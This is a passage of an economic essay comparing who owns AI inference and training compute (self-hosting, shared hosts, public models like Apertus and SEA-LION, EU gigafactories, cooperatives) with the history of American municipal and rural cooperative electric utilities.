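Owners may not notice the waste, because standard monitoring software counts a chip as busy whenever it is working on anything. Patil warns that the reading can be high even when the chip is handling a single request. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one chip at 70 percent utilization produced about 288 million tokens a month. That is about 110 tokens a second, compared with more than 6,000 in Patil's best Llama run. The two tests may have used different models, but the low rate suggests that the chip spent most of its time working on very few requests. Its owner would have had to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to match the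 price of a service charging $0.60 per million, or 14.9 billion if the service charged $0.15.

Shared services do charge such prices. Groq makes its own inference chips and sells the output of open-weight models. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) gives its listed price for the same Llama model as 5 cents per million input tokens and 8 cents per million output tokens. Patil's requests have two input tokens for each output token, so Groq would charge 18 cents per million output tokens, including the input. Patil's self-hosted server never cost less than 31 cents per million output tokens with this model, or 24 cents with its weights compressed to one byte each.

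The comparison is a little unfair to self-hosting, since $6.98 is a high price for renting an H100. At October's transaction price of $2.74, the cost at 25 requests per second would be about 14 cents, which is below Groq's price. But the owner would need more than two million requests a day to sustain that rate, and an owner with that much traffic is already close to being a shared service.

### The break-even study

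Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results for owners in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They compared the cost of buying chips and running nine open-weight models with the price of the same number of tokens from closed models.

| Size of model | Chips | Price of chips | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (24–32 billion weights) | One consumer graphics card | $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 months |
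| Medium (70–120 billion) | One or two A100s | $15,000–30,000 | 2.3 to 34 months |
| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | Four to sixteen A100s | $60,000–240,000 | 4.3 to 69 months |

The range within each row depends mostly on which closed model the owner would otherwise use. Claude Opus 4 cost $75 per million output tokens and GPT-5 cost $10, so replacing Opus 4 repaid the investment much sooner. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost a third as much as Opus 4, which would roughly triple the break-even times against it.

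The study assumes the owner uses the machine's full capacity for eight hours a day, 20 days a month. Its costs include the chips and their electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but not staff, maintenance or the rest of the server. Red Hat, which sells software for self-hosting, says companies often overlook staff costs.

The assumption about use matters most, and it conflicts with the study's own description of the owners. Pan and colleagues expect a small business to use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At GPT-5's prices and the study's mix of input and output, 10 million tokens cost about $71, so a $2,000 card would take more than two years to pay for itself. They describe a large enterprise as one that uses over 50 million tokens a month. Fifty million tokens would cost $354 from GPT-5, so the $240,000 machine for the largest model, Kimi K2, would take more than 50 years to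 break even. A company would have to use about ten times as many tokens to break even in the 69 months given in the table.

Pan and colleagues assume that sixteen A100s running Kimi K2 produce only 800 tokens a second, or 50 per chip. Erdil's 54 newer chips produce about 530 each running DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that the machines in the study are running small batches. A busy owner with good software could recover the money sooner than Pan and colleagues estimate.

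*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) shows that the time a graphics card takes to break even depends heavily on volume. In one comparison, a card breaks even in about 290 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, at 1 million.

All these break-even times against closed models combine the effects of switching to an open-weight model and owning the machine that runs it. A company that switches from GPT-5 to an open-weight model saves money wherever the model runs, because the model is cheaper. Whether owning the machine saves anything more depends on how its cost compares with renting the same model from a shared host. Groq's prices suggest that owning doesn't save most users money.

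### How utilization differs from load factor

Utilization has much the same effect on an AI server as load factor had on a power plant. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, when its inference service used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. That is equivalent to a load factor of 82 percent. In 1907, American central stations produced about 25 percent of what their generators could have made. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's utilization, because its figures count the servers assigned to inference and don't measure how full their batches were.

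DeepSeek also used spare servers for research and training at night, when customers didn't need them, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the company's account. Insull had to find customers for his idle generators, but an AI developer can usually use idle chips itself. Its customers can also postpone some requests. Someone who wants a thousand documents summarised by morning doesn't mind when the server does it, whereas a theater needs its lights on during the play.

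Low use is more wasteful with chips than it was with generators. A hotel that turned down its engine saved coal, but turning off a chip saves little. An A100's $15,000 purchase price, spread over four years, comes to 43 cents an hour whether or not the chip is running. Its electricity at full power adds only about 6 cents an hour at Pan and colleagues' rate.

The biggest difference is that a central station could pool only the customers its wires reached, while a server can answer people on any continent because text takes up so little data. Erdil notes that the trip to a server and back often takes about a tenth of a second. One server could work in turn for offices in London, San Francisco and Singapore, each of which would otherwise leave its own machine idle for most of the day. This pooling is still incomplete. DeepSeek's demand fell when it was night in Beijing, even though people used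 its models all over the world.

Cheap transport makes private machines harder to justify, but it also weakens the case for concentrated ownership. In 1905, a factory owner who wanted to share generators with other users normally had to buy from the local electric company. Today, someone who wants to share chips can choose among many hosts, in any location, that run the same open-weight model. Using 2024 prices for two Llama models, Erdil found that the fastest host charged less than twice what it would have cost to rent the chips, which suggests a competitive market.

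Hosts don't need to be enormous, either. DeepSeek's 278 servers held 2,224 chips when its models were among the most popular in the world. At the company's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 226.75 servers in use on average cost $87,072 a day, or about $32 million a year. The argument for concentrated ownership depends on economies of scale that persist until there is room for only a few suppliers, and batching does not provide them.

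Large operators have other advantages. Mazurek and Schreiber point out that guaranteeing a minimum speed forces a host to run smaller batches, which hurts small operators more than large ones. Good engineers also help. SemiAnalysis found that software work made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release. Those improvements went into free software, so others could benefit from them.

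Access to cheap chips may matter more than either. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, costs a hyperscaler $2.31 an hour to own and run. The median advertised rent for recent chips, some much less powerful, was $5.45 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. A host that rents its chips could fill every batch and still have higher costs than Amazon or Google. Part of that gap comes from the chip shortage, so it may narrow.

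### Reasons to own anyway

Some organizations have good reasons to pay more. Pan and colleagues mention privacy, laws about where data must stay, and the difficulty of changing suppliers. At $20 an hour, the example server costs about $175,000 a year, and at 5 percent use it produces about 16 billion tokens. A shared host charging $1 per million would supply the same tokens for $16,000, so the owner pays almost $160,000 a year extra for confidentiality and control. A bank might well consider that cheap, but a small law firm probably couldn't afford it.

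Owning also protects against rising rents. A company that bought H100s in 2025 avoided the 2026 increases, but it risked better chips making its own obsolete.

Steady, heavy use can make ownership worth the money even without these benefits. Patil, in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, compares self-hosting to renting a car, which is wasteful for one shopping trip but sensible for a two-week tour. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, could give more companies steady, heavy use. A company running 300 agents has 300 conversations going at once, so it can fill a batch by itself. Goedecke's point that a host can't batch one user's tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it, applies only within a single conversation. Similarly, the hundreds of machines in a large factory evened out one another's demand for power. Red Hat recommends that owners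 put all their departments on the same machines and run background jobs after the staff go home.

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) gives the most favorable figures for this kind of use. It describes training an 8-billion-weight model to carry out a particular workflow, such as a type of customer conversation, at a one-time cost of $50 to $80. Running the model on a reserved A100 at $2.50 an hour cost about one sixty-fifth as much per token as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of that saving surely comes from using a small model, which a shared host could also run. The estimate also relies on batching, which means processing many requests at once. The chip costs $60 a day, so a company with only 100 conversations a day would pay 60 cents for each.

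The most likely private owners are therefore large organizations with confidential information to protect or hundreds of agents to run. There are thousands of such organizations, so ownership of inference could spread well beyond the hyperscalers without reaching many small businesses or households.

### Is there a demand charge for AI?

Electric companies used the demand charge to win over customers who could have generated their own power. Some AI pricing might have the same effect. Patil lists three common discounts: about half off for work that can wait, roughly 90 percent off for input that the supplier has recently processed and stored, and negotiated prices for large customers. DeepSeek also charged developers less during off-peak hours in 2025, according to Capital Brief.

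The discounts for off-peak customers and those willing to wait reflect real savings, since these customers use chips that would otherwise be idle. The discounts are closer to the time-of-day prices that electric companies debated in 1898 than to the demand charge, and suppliers would have reason to offer them even if nobody could self-host. Still, they make owning a server less attractive, because an owner would run overnight jobs to keep the machine busy, and shared suppliers will do those jobs at half price.

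Volume discounts fit Neufeld's account of the demand charge better because they go to heavy users, who would find it cheapest to run their own machines. But sellers may have many other reasons to charge large customers less, including a lower cost of serving them. A stronger test would compare two customers with the same volume and pattern of use, only one of whom could easily switch to an open-weight model. If that customer paid less, the discount would be serving the purpose Neufeld attributes to the demand charge. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison, because the contracts are mostly secret.

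Subscriptions resemble the demand charge less closely. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 1 million tokens pays $20 per million, while someone who uses 10 million pays $2 per million, so heavy users get a lower average price, as they did under the demand charge. But the fee doesn't depend on the subscriber's peak use, and few people with a $20 subscription would otherwise rent a server. Suppliers may offer subscriptions simply because they found that people dislike paying by the token.

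Closed developers also have less need for such a charge than electric companies did. A factory's own engine made the same electricity as the central station, but an open-weight model gives different answers from Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI have to compete with the cost of self-hosting only for work that an open-weight model does well enough.

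## Public ownership: municipal utilities and publicly owned AI

Sharing machines makes electricity and inference cheaper for most users, and the shared machines can be publicly owned. Thousands of American towns once owned their electric systems, and a few governments now train AI models or help pay for the computers. Towns could start a system fairly easily while the business was young and local. They struggled once private companies built regional networks, and have rarely managed to take over a system since.

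### Why towns built their own plants

On 31 March 1880, mechanics in the farming town of Wabash, Indiana, connected a threshing-machine engine to a generator in the courthouse basement and lit the square. The council had decided to own the lights instead of granting a company a franchise. The American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities, counts Wabash's as the first, two years before Edison's Pearl Street station opened.

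The economist David Schap's dissertation, *History of municipal ownership in the electric-power industry in the United States*, gives three main reasons why towns chose public ownership between 1882 and 1923. Many towns had too few people to attract private capital. There was no workable system of regulation, so a town that disliked a private company's rates could do little except build its own plant. The public also resented the companies' corrupting influence on politics.

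The lack of regulation can't fully explain why towns built their own electric systems, because nearly every state had some form of oversight by 1914 and the number of municipal systems didn't peak until the early 1920s. Small towns that investors passed over would have had the same reason to build with or without a state commission.

In large cities, corruption mattered more. Tom Johnson, who became mayor of Cleveland in 1901 after making his fortune in streetcars, called the utility companies "a bunch of thieves. I ought to know. I was one of them." *Municipal Ownership*, a history of Cleveland's public services from Case Western Reserve University, describes how Johnson's ally Newton Baker opened the country's largest municipal plant there in 1914. Baker had promised that public ownership would purify city politics, but by the 1930s mayors were using the plant to find jobs for their political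 friends.

### Three thousand systems and a twentieth of the power

Municipal systems generated about 8 percent of the country's electricity around 1900 and 5 percent in 1932. The number of systems rose to more than 3,000 in the early 1920s and then fell to about 1,900 by 1930, according to figures that the American Public Power Association takes from Schap's later book. Accounts of the period can seem to conflict because the number of systems and their share of output changed differently. Private companies were growing much faster, so the municipal share shrank even while towns were founding systems. If the whole industry grew at about 12 percent a year, municipal output still rose roughly twentyfold between 1900 and 1932.

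According to Schap's dissertation, more than 1,000 systems, over a third of the total, disappeared between 1924 and 1932. The association describes a decline of nearly 40 percent by 1930. A drop from about 3,100 systems to 1,900 fits both descriptions.

Municipal systems' share of generation also understates their importance to customers, because a town can buy all the power it supplies. Municipal and other public power utilities now serve 49 million people, or about one American in seven.

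### Private networks

Schap attributes the losses after 1924 mainly to the spread of privately owned networks that joined towns together. Suppose ten towns each need 300 kilowatts at their busiest, and each keeps a second 300-kilowatt engine in case the first breaks down. Together they own 6,000 kilowatts of capacity. A company that runs a line through all ten can supply them with 3,000 kilowatts and perhaps 600 in reserve, or less if the towns peak at different hours. It can also replace the twenty small engines with a few large turbines.

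Schap found that the towns were unable to combine to share a plant, or could do so only at great expense. Ten councils would have had to agree on where to put the plant and who would pay for it, and a council's authority normally ended at the town limits. A holding company, by contrast, could buy the local systems one at a time, and hundreds of towns gave up their service areas to such companies.

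The decline stopped in the 1930s. Better diesel engines made small plants cheaper to run, and the federal government subsidised municipal systems and sold them power from its dams on favorable terms. The number of systems has stayed near 2,000 ever since. Many of the remaining systems stopped generating power, or never started, and kept only the local wires. Small owners were at the least disadvantage there because, as Thompson found, average costs fall only slightly when a utility adds customers and sales together.

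But owning the wires was not enough if a rival controlled the supply. In Cleveland, the privately owned Cleveland Electric Illuminating competed with the city plant for customers and for years refused to connect the two systems, even for emergencies. The city plant was old and badly maintained, and its customers suffered frequent outages. The plant stopped generating in 1975. In 1977, a federal licensing board found that the company had rigged its interconnection policies to cause the failures, and ordered the company to carry cheaper power to the city from New York State's public supplier. The city defaulted on its debts in 1978, partly because of what it owed the company, but voters refused to sell the system. The city still owns it, under the name Cleveland Public Power.

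### Five takeovers out of 64

A town that wants a municipal utility today usually has to buy an existing system from a company that doesn't want to sell. *Electric Utility Municipalization* (Bishop, Bulkley and Wall, 2025), a review for the consulting firm Brattle, counted about 64 such attempts that had ended in the previous 25 years. Seven produced a municipal utility, but two of those towns later sold the system back, leaving five, or 8 percent. The five started with about 37,000 customers between them, and two were Alaskan communities with fewer than 75 customers each. Nobody has completed a takeover since 2013, and 21 newer attempts have failed.

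The price is a large part of the problem. Winter Park, Florida, expected to pay about $16 million for its system and paid $42 million, including $12 million for the company's business as a going concern and $10.7 million for assets the company could no longer fully use. Boulder, Colorado, spent nearly $29 million over a decade without acquiring anything. A study for Chicago predicted rates would be more than 40 percent higher in the first year of city ownership. In 2023, Maine's voters rejected a statewide takeover by 70 percent to 30.

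The 8 percent figure slightly understates the success of public ownership. Bishop and colleagues count attempts that towns dropped early as failures, and they leave out new systems that towns build on undeveloped land or former military bases. A failed attempt can also achieve some of its aims. Boulder wanted cleaner power, and its settlement committed the utility, Xcel, to cutting carbon emissions by 80 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. Franklin Roosevelt described this kind of leverage in 1932, when he called a community's right to its own utility a "birch rod" to keep in the cupboard. Towns that complete a takeover can also benefit eventually. Winter Park's rates were higher than the former utility's at first, but 20 years later they are lower.

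The record of takeovers is a warning mainly for people who want to nationalize OpenAI or Anthropic. A government that trains its own model doesn't have to buy anyone out, so its position is closer to Wabash's in 1880 than to Boulder's in 2010.

### Apertus, the Swiss public model

Schap's reasons have rough counterparts in AI. Small languages correspond to small towns, since a developer has little to gain from improving its service for speakers of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Few governments complain that AI companies bribe their officials, but many worry about depending on these companies. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, warns that a foreign provider's service may be unreliable in an emergency such as a cyberattack. The comparison with small towns is weaker than it looks, though, because a town that investors passed over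 had no electricity at all, whereas a Romansh speaker can use ChatGPT in German.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the national supercomputing center in September 2025. The team trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They published the weights, the training code and the means to reproduce the data, so anyone with enough chips could repeat the work. Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer. Lu and colleagues, some of whom helped to build Apertus, say the arrival of Alps prompted the project.

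Lu and colleagues also collected figures for other models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Who trained it | Weights | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3 | Singapore's public AI program, starting from a Meta model | 70 billion | 76,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Allen Institute, a nonprofit | 32 billion | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 2.8 million |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 6 million |
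| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 6.4 million |

The chips differ, so the hours are only roughly comparable, but the Swiss used about as much compute as Meta did for a model of the same size released in April 2024. At rents of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost $12 to $18 million, which a small country can afford. DeepSeek trained a model with almost ten times as many weights in less than half the chip-hours, mainly because it used a mixture-of-experts design and its chips did the arithmetic at lower precision. Lu and colleagues say governments tend to underestimate the software that large training runs need, which can double efficiency and which nobody sells ready-made.

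Frontier developers work at a much larger scale. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was roughly 160 times that of Alps, which Swiss scientists also need for other research. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent as much on compute and infrastructure every three or four hours as the Apertus run cost. That spending includes serving customers, but even a much smaller share of it would far exceed what the Swiss project spent. Frontier models may already be too expensive for most countries to build, much as efficient power systems became too large for individual towns in the 1920s.

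Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus had the best multilingual results of any fully open model of its size, and sometimes beat models whose developers publish only the weights. They also followed stricter rules than most companies, leaving out documents whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect them, even when someone had copied the text before the owner objected. A public body may have little choice but to follow such rules, which leave it with less training data than its competitors.

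*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times a year after its release, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person can download a model many times and never run it. There is better evidence that Apertus meets some local needs. A version adapted for the canton of Ticino does in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *APERTVS.ai*. *Lia Rumantscha: Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026) reports a marked improvement in Romansh, which the language's umbrella organisation credits partly to its own translation system.

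Keeping the model current is a continuing expense. The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, ten months after the first, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that it can work with images and audio. The team also lacked the steady user feedback a company gets from its own chatbot. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* explains that Apertus is a base for other services and was not meant to be a Swiss ChatGPT. In September 2026 the researchers arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant run by the private company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

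### Buying the base model wholesale

Singapore found a way to own a model that took far less computing. Its government-funded team trained the first SEA-LION models, which were small at 3 and 7 billion weights, from scratch in 2023, partly because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. Once developers began to publish better models under looser licences, the team switched to training one of those further on Southeast Asian languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. The further training for the 70-billion-weight version took about an eightieth of the chip-hours that the Swiss used. The team later moved down to 27 billion weights because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

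This is close to what many American towns did when they shut down their generators but kept their wires. The Singaporeans left the part with the largest economies of scale to someone else and kept control of the part that local users notice most. Singapore is as exposed as those towns were, because it needs someone to keep publishing good open weights, just as they needed a supplier willing to sell them power. But Singapore is better off than Cleveland was in one respect, because Meta can't switch off a model that has already been downloaded.

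Smaller governments can get even the adaptation wrong. Lu and colleagues report that New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot to answer legal questions and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

### Gigafactories and research computers

The European Union has proposed the public project closest to frontier scale. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories". Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, giving it about four times the power of the largest data center now running in the EU. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid to catch up* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU and its member states are to provide about €10 billion of the €30 billion cost. Private investors are supposed to supply the rest. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened. The chips will come from American companies.

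Seven sites would have at least 700,000 chips. If each chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the sites would together match the computing capacity that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. But by Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs, the €30 billion budget would pay for only about half that capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend more than €30 billion every three weeks in 2026.

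Dividing the chips among seven sites also makes them less useful for training one very large model. The EU raised the number of sites after strong interest in an earlier round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, and it relies on member states to match its funding. Governments presumably want the data centers they pay for to be in their own countries. This looks like the problem American towns had in the 1920s, when they needed to build together but couldn't agree on terms. The EU at least has institutions for making such agreements and already buys supercomputers jointly. One of them, JUPITER, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

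It's doubtful whether the gigafactories would count as publicly owned. If private investors provide two-thirds of the money, they will probably expect to own much of the equipment and have a say in who uses it. A municipal utility, by contrast, still owned its plant when it borrowed from private lenders, so the gigafactories may turn out to be more like subsidized private power companies.

American public programs are smaller and mostly serve researchers. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of compute and data. That is about $433 million a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure every four days. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in 2024 that relied partly on company donations. New York State and a group of universities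 founded Empire AI the same year with about $400 million of public and private money, and a 2025 California law required plans for a public cloud called CalCompute. These programs can help universities study AI, but they aren't designed to supply it to a town's residents.

### Streets and tokens

A town could enter the electricity business because it controlled its streets. A private company needed a franchise from the council to put up poles, and the council could refuse to renew it or could build the town's own lines. Once the town owned the only wires, residents had to buy from it or generate their own power, which gave the town a dependable income to repay its bonds.

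No town controls the connection through which its residents use AI models. A resident of Zurich can open ChatGPT as easily as Apertus, and even a national government could stop this only by blocking foreign services. A public model therefore has no captive customers. Jackson (2024), in *Expanding Access to Public AI Models*, argues that governments should set up AI utilities that charge for use and reinvest the revenue, because public research projects that give their models away have no income to maintain them. He is right about the lack of income, but his examples had protections that a public AI utility would lack. The BBC, for example, is funded by a licence fee that British law requires viewers to pay.

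But controlling the streets didn't always give a city a monopoly on electricity. In Cleveland, customers of the municipal system could switch to the private company, and after the Second World War the municipal system supplied only about 20 percent of the electricity used in the city. It still survived, because its electricity was interchangeable with the private company's and cost less. Quality may be the larger obstacle for public AI, since a low price won't help Apertus much where its answers are worse.

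Defenders of public AI can reply that governments control other things developers need. Data centers require land, permits and grid connections, and a government could demand compute for public use in return. A national government might get good terms this way. A town has much less bargaining power, since the developer can build in the next county and still serve the town's residents.

Governments also hold court rulings, health records and archives that companies can't freely copy. So far they have made little use of this advantage. The Swiss team relied on public text for the original training and lists Swiss data that it might add later. In Singapore, the team had to interview people in the field about subjects, such as rural farming, that nobody had written about online.

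Purchasing is the most promising of these powers. Early municipal plants mainly lit the streets and ran the trolleys, so the town was its own first customer. A government could likewise run a public model for its own translation, records and correspondence, where confidentiality matters more than having the best model. With thousands of employees, it could keep its servers busy enough to avoid most of the waste that makes private machines expensive. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its agencies to use the national model, and both also use commercial ones. France and Germany have instead arranged to buy from two European companies, Mistral AI and SAP.

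A public model could help even a government that keeps buying from OpenAI, because the government could threaten to switch when the contract comes up for renewal. Like Roosevelt's birch rod, the threat works only if the supplier believes the government would use it. That is already believable for translating documents in Ticino, but Apertus would have to get much better before it was believable for writing software or running agents.

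## Cooperative ownership: rural electric cooperatives and pooled computing

In 1930, nearly nine in ten nonfarm homes in America had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. Investors mostly declined to build lines to farms, and municipal systems seldom helped because a town's wires usually stopped near the town limits. By the mid-1950s almost every farm had power, and hundreds of thousands of farmers owned a share of the lines that supplied it.

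### Farms the utilities passed over

Engineers had known since 1915 how to send power 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, an in-house history of the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that later financed rural lines. The obstacle to serving them was the small number of customers per mile. Power companies usually charged farmers $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for a line, then charged them more for electricity than people paid in town.

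In the 1920s, a committee funded largely by the electric industry ran a six-mile line past 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota, and equipped ten of them with practically every electrical device then on sale. The farmers' operating costs fell. But Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) points out that they got the electricity free, so the experiment showed that farmers could use power but not whether they would pay for it.

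The companies did serve some farms. The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2 percent in 1925 to 10 percent in 1930, then barely moved during the Depression. Econ Focus cites another explanation for the slow progress, from the economist John Neufeld. Utilities had wired the cities quickly because rivals might get there first, but by the 1930s holding companies had bought many of those rivals, and utilities faced no such competition in the countryside.

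### Why the loans went to cooperatives

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, with $100 million to spend. Its first head was Morris Cooke, an engineer. His staff had calculated the cost of rural lines for New York State and concluded that companies overstated it by $300 to $1,500 a mile.

A committee of utilities offered to take all the money the agency had. It told Cooke that nearly every farm with a serious need for electricity already had it, although nine in ten farms still lacked it. Cooke rejected the proposal, saying he already had many sound projects to fund, a large share of them from public bodies and farm cooperatives. He also did not accept that farmers were too poor for electricity. In his first radio message, he pointed out that for every farm with electricity in the Mississippi Valley, seven had cars and four had telephones.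 He turned away individual companies whose planned rates he thought too high. His first four loans went to three cooperatives and a town.

Many utilities avoided REA loans because they expected to lose money at the rates the agency required. The loans also restricted what a company could do after taking the money, the economic historian Carl Kitchens told Econ Focus. In 1936, Congress ordered the agency to prefer public bodies and nonprofit associations. Cooperatives ended up with 90 percent of the funds, partly because of this preference and partly because utilities thought serving farms was a bad business.

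Farmers already knew how cooperatives worked, since they used them to buy seed and fertilizer. But only 33 electric cooperatives existed in 1930, and many farmers distrusted the idea after dairy cooperatives failed in the 1920s. Private companies sent people to organizing meetings to ask alarming questions about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted. A member risked only the $5 joining fee, although that was a lot of money to some. One organizer in South Carolina sometimes accepted $2 in cash and a note for the rest.

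Most states had no law for electric cooperatives. The REA wrote a model law that gave each member one vote and exempted cooperatives from state price regulation, on the theory that customers who elect the board can regulate themselves. By 1940, 23 states had passed it. Governments still largely leave cooperatives alone for this reason, according to the law article *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2026).

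### Cheap money and cheaper lines

REA loans ran for 25 years at about 3 percent interest, when similar loans cost 6 percent. A typical loan was for $230,000, which paid for 250 miles of line to about 800 customers, or $920 a mile. These figures, from *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013), allow a rough comparison of how much the government's credit and its engineering each affected the monthly loan payment per customer.

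| | Loan at 6 percent | Loan at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Line at $2,000 a mile | $4.03 | $2.96 |
| Line at $920 a mile | $1.85 | $1.36 |

Reducing the cost of building lines saved more than lowering interest rates. The agency's engineers doubled the distance between poles, removed bulky hardware and had crews build lines using assembly-line methods. The table probably overstates the engineers' savings somewhat, because the $2,000 was the companies' estimate and Cooke considered such estimates inflated.

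Power was a cooperative's largest expense, at about three-quarters of its payments. Few cooperatives generated any, and most bought it wholesale from the private utilities that had declined to serve their members. The REA refused to lend if the wholesale price was too high. When a utility wouldn't offer about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the agency could lend the cooperative money for a diesel plant. It seldom had to, and only 3.7 percent of its loan money went to generating plants, but the threat helped bring wholesale prices down.

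Two other privileges lowered cooperatives' costs. The laws governing the Tennessee Valley Authority (1933) and the Bonneville dam (1937) gave public bodies and cooperatives first claim on the power, ahead of private companies. This federal power preference became more important as more of the dams began running. Federal law also exempts an electric cooperative from income tax if at least 85 percent of its income comes from members.

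By 1940, REA-financed lines had reached 956,000 farms. About 890 cooperatives now own 42 percent of the country's distribution lines and serve about 12 percent of its people, according to Aii's *How Data Centers, Copper Thieves, and Pipeline Physics Are Converging*. Cooperatives still mainly serve the areas that investors had least reason to want, and they collect less than $23,000 a year per mile of line, compared with more than $111,000 for other utilities.

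### Did ownership matter, or only electricity?

Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, in the states with most of the early projects. They compared each county's change between about 1930 and 1940 with the value of the REA loans it received per farm. The REA favored places near existing power lines, where service was cheaper, so they adjusted for the distance to the nearest line and the nearest power plant. They also adjusted for other New Deal spending and for conditions before the program.

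They then ran the same analysis on the 1920s, before any loans existed, and found no sign that the counties that later got loans were already doing better. If those counties had been doing better, the estimates would have included improvements the REA didn't cause.

Farming was shrinking in most of these counties during the Depression, and the loans slowed the decline. In a county with the average loan of $77 per farm, the value of farm output fell by about 12 percent when it would otherwise have fallen by 15. The value of farmland and buildings per acre fell by about 16 percent instead of 20. The loans also accounted for about an eighth of the fall in infant mortality. They had mostly small effects on business outside farming.

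The program cost taxpayers little. If cooperatives would otherwise have paid 5 percent interest, the low rate was worth $43,389 on the typical loan, or 19 percent of the amount borrowed. At the end of 1942, only 0.7 percent of borrowers were behind on principal, and more than half were ahead of schedule.

This is good evidence about electrification but weak evidence about ownership. The study compares counties that received more and less REA money, and nearly all of that money went to cooperatives. It therefore can't show whether a private company with the same loan would have done as much for the same farms. The repayment record is better evidence about ownership. It shows that customers could run their own utility well enough to pay off its debts in places that companies had called unprofitable, at least when they had cheap lines, cheap credit and a lot of free advice.

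Burnett and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Rural Electric Cooperatives and Agricultural Persistence*, address the question more directly by comparing counties with and without a cooperative. They use 122 years of data, compare counties within the same state and year, and adjust for differences that predate the cooperatives. By 2022, cooperative counties had kept about 15 percent more of their farms. The United States lost nearly three-quarters of its farms after 1930, so if a county without a cooperative kept 27 of every 100 farms, a county with one kept about 31. Burnett and Fitzgerald detected no effect on population, manufacturing or retail trade.

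Almost none of the difference appeared before 1950, which is consistent with Kitchens and Fishback, who found no significant effect on the number of farms in the 1930s. By the mid-1950s farms nearly everywhere had electricity, so unequal access alone can't explain why the difference grew after that. The cause might be a head start in using electricity, as Burnett and Fitzgerald suggest, or the prices and service that cooperatives offered.

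The difference might also come from the places where cooperatives formed. It doesn't appear in a raw comparison of counties, only after statistical adjustments, so it depends on those adjustments being right. A better test of ownership would follow neighboring farms that got power in the same year, some from a cooperative and some from a company.

### Whom does AI serve badly?

The cooperatives depended on four things: customers nobody else would serve, public credit, a low-cost standard design and bulk power from other producers. Of these, AI most lacks the unserved customers. Commercial AI already reaches more than a billion people, many of them at no charge, and no group the size of America's farmers is waiting for access.

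Some users, such as speakers of small languages, do get poor service, though. Models are trained on little text in those languages and make more mistakes in them. They may also split the same sentence into more tokens, so a speaker pays more for the same answer, much as farmers paid more per kilowatt-hour than people in town.

The computing needed to adapt an existing model to more languages is surprisingly cheap. Singapore's adaptation of a 70-billion-weight model to Southeast Asian languages took 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $150,000 to $230,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. A similar job for Romansh, which has roughly 60,000 speakers, would cost $2.50 to $4 per speaker. That is less than a farmer paid to join an electric cooperative in 1939, even before adjusting for inflation. Staff and collecting good text would probably cost much more than the chips.

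That favors cooperatives, because the speakers can supply the text. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community for recordings and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train speech recognition software. A foreign company would have found it harder to persuade the same people to help.

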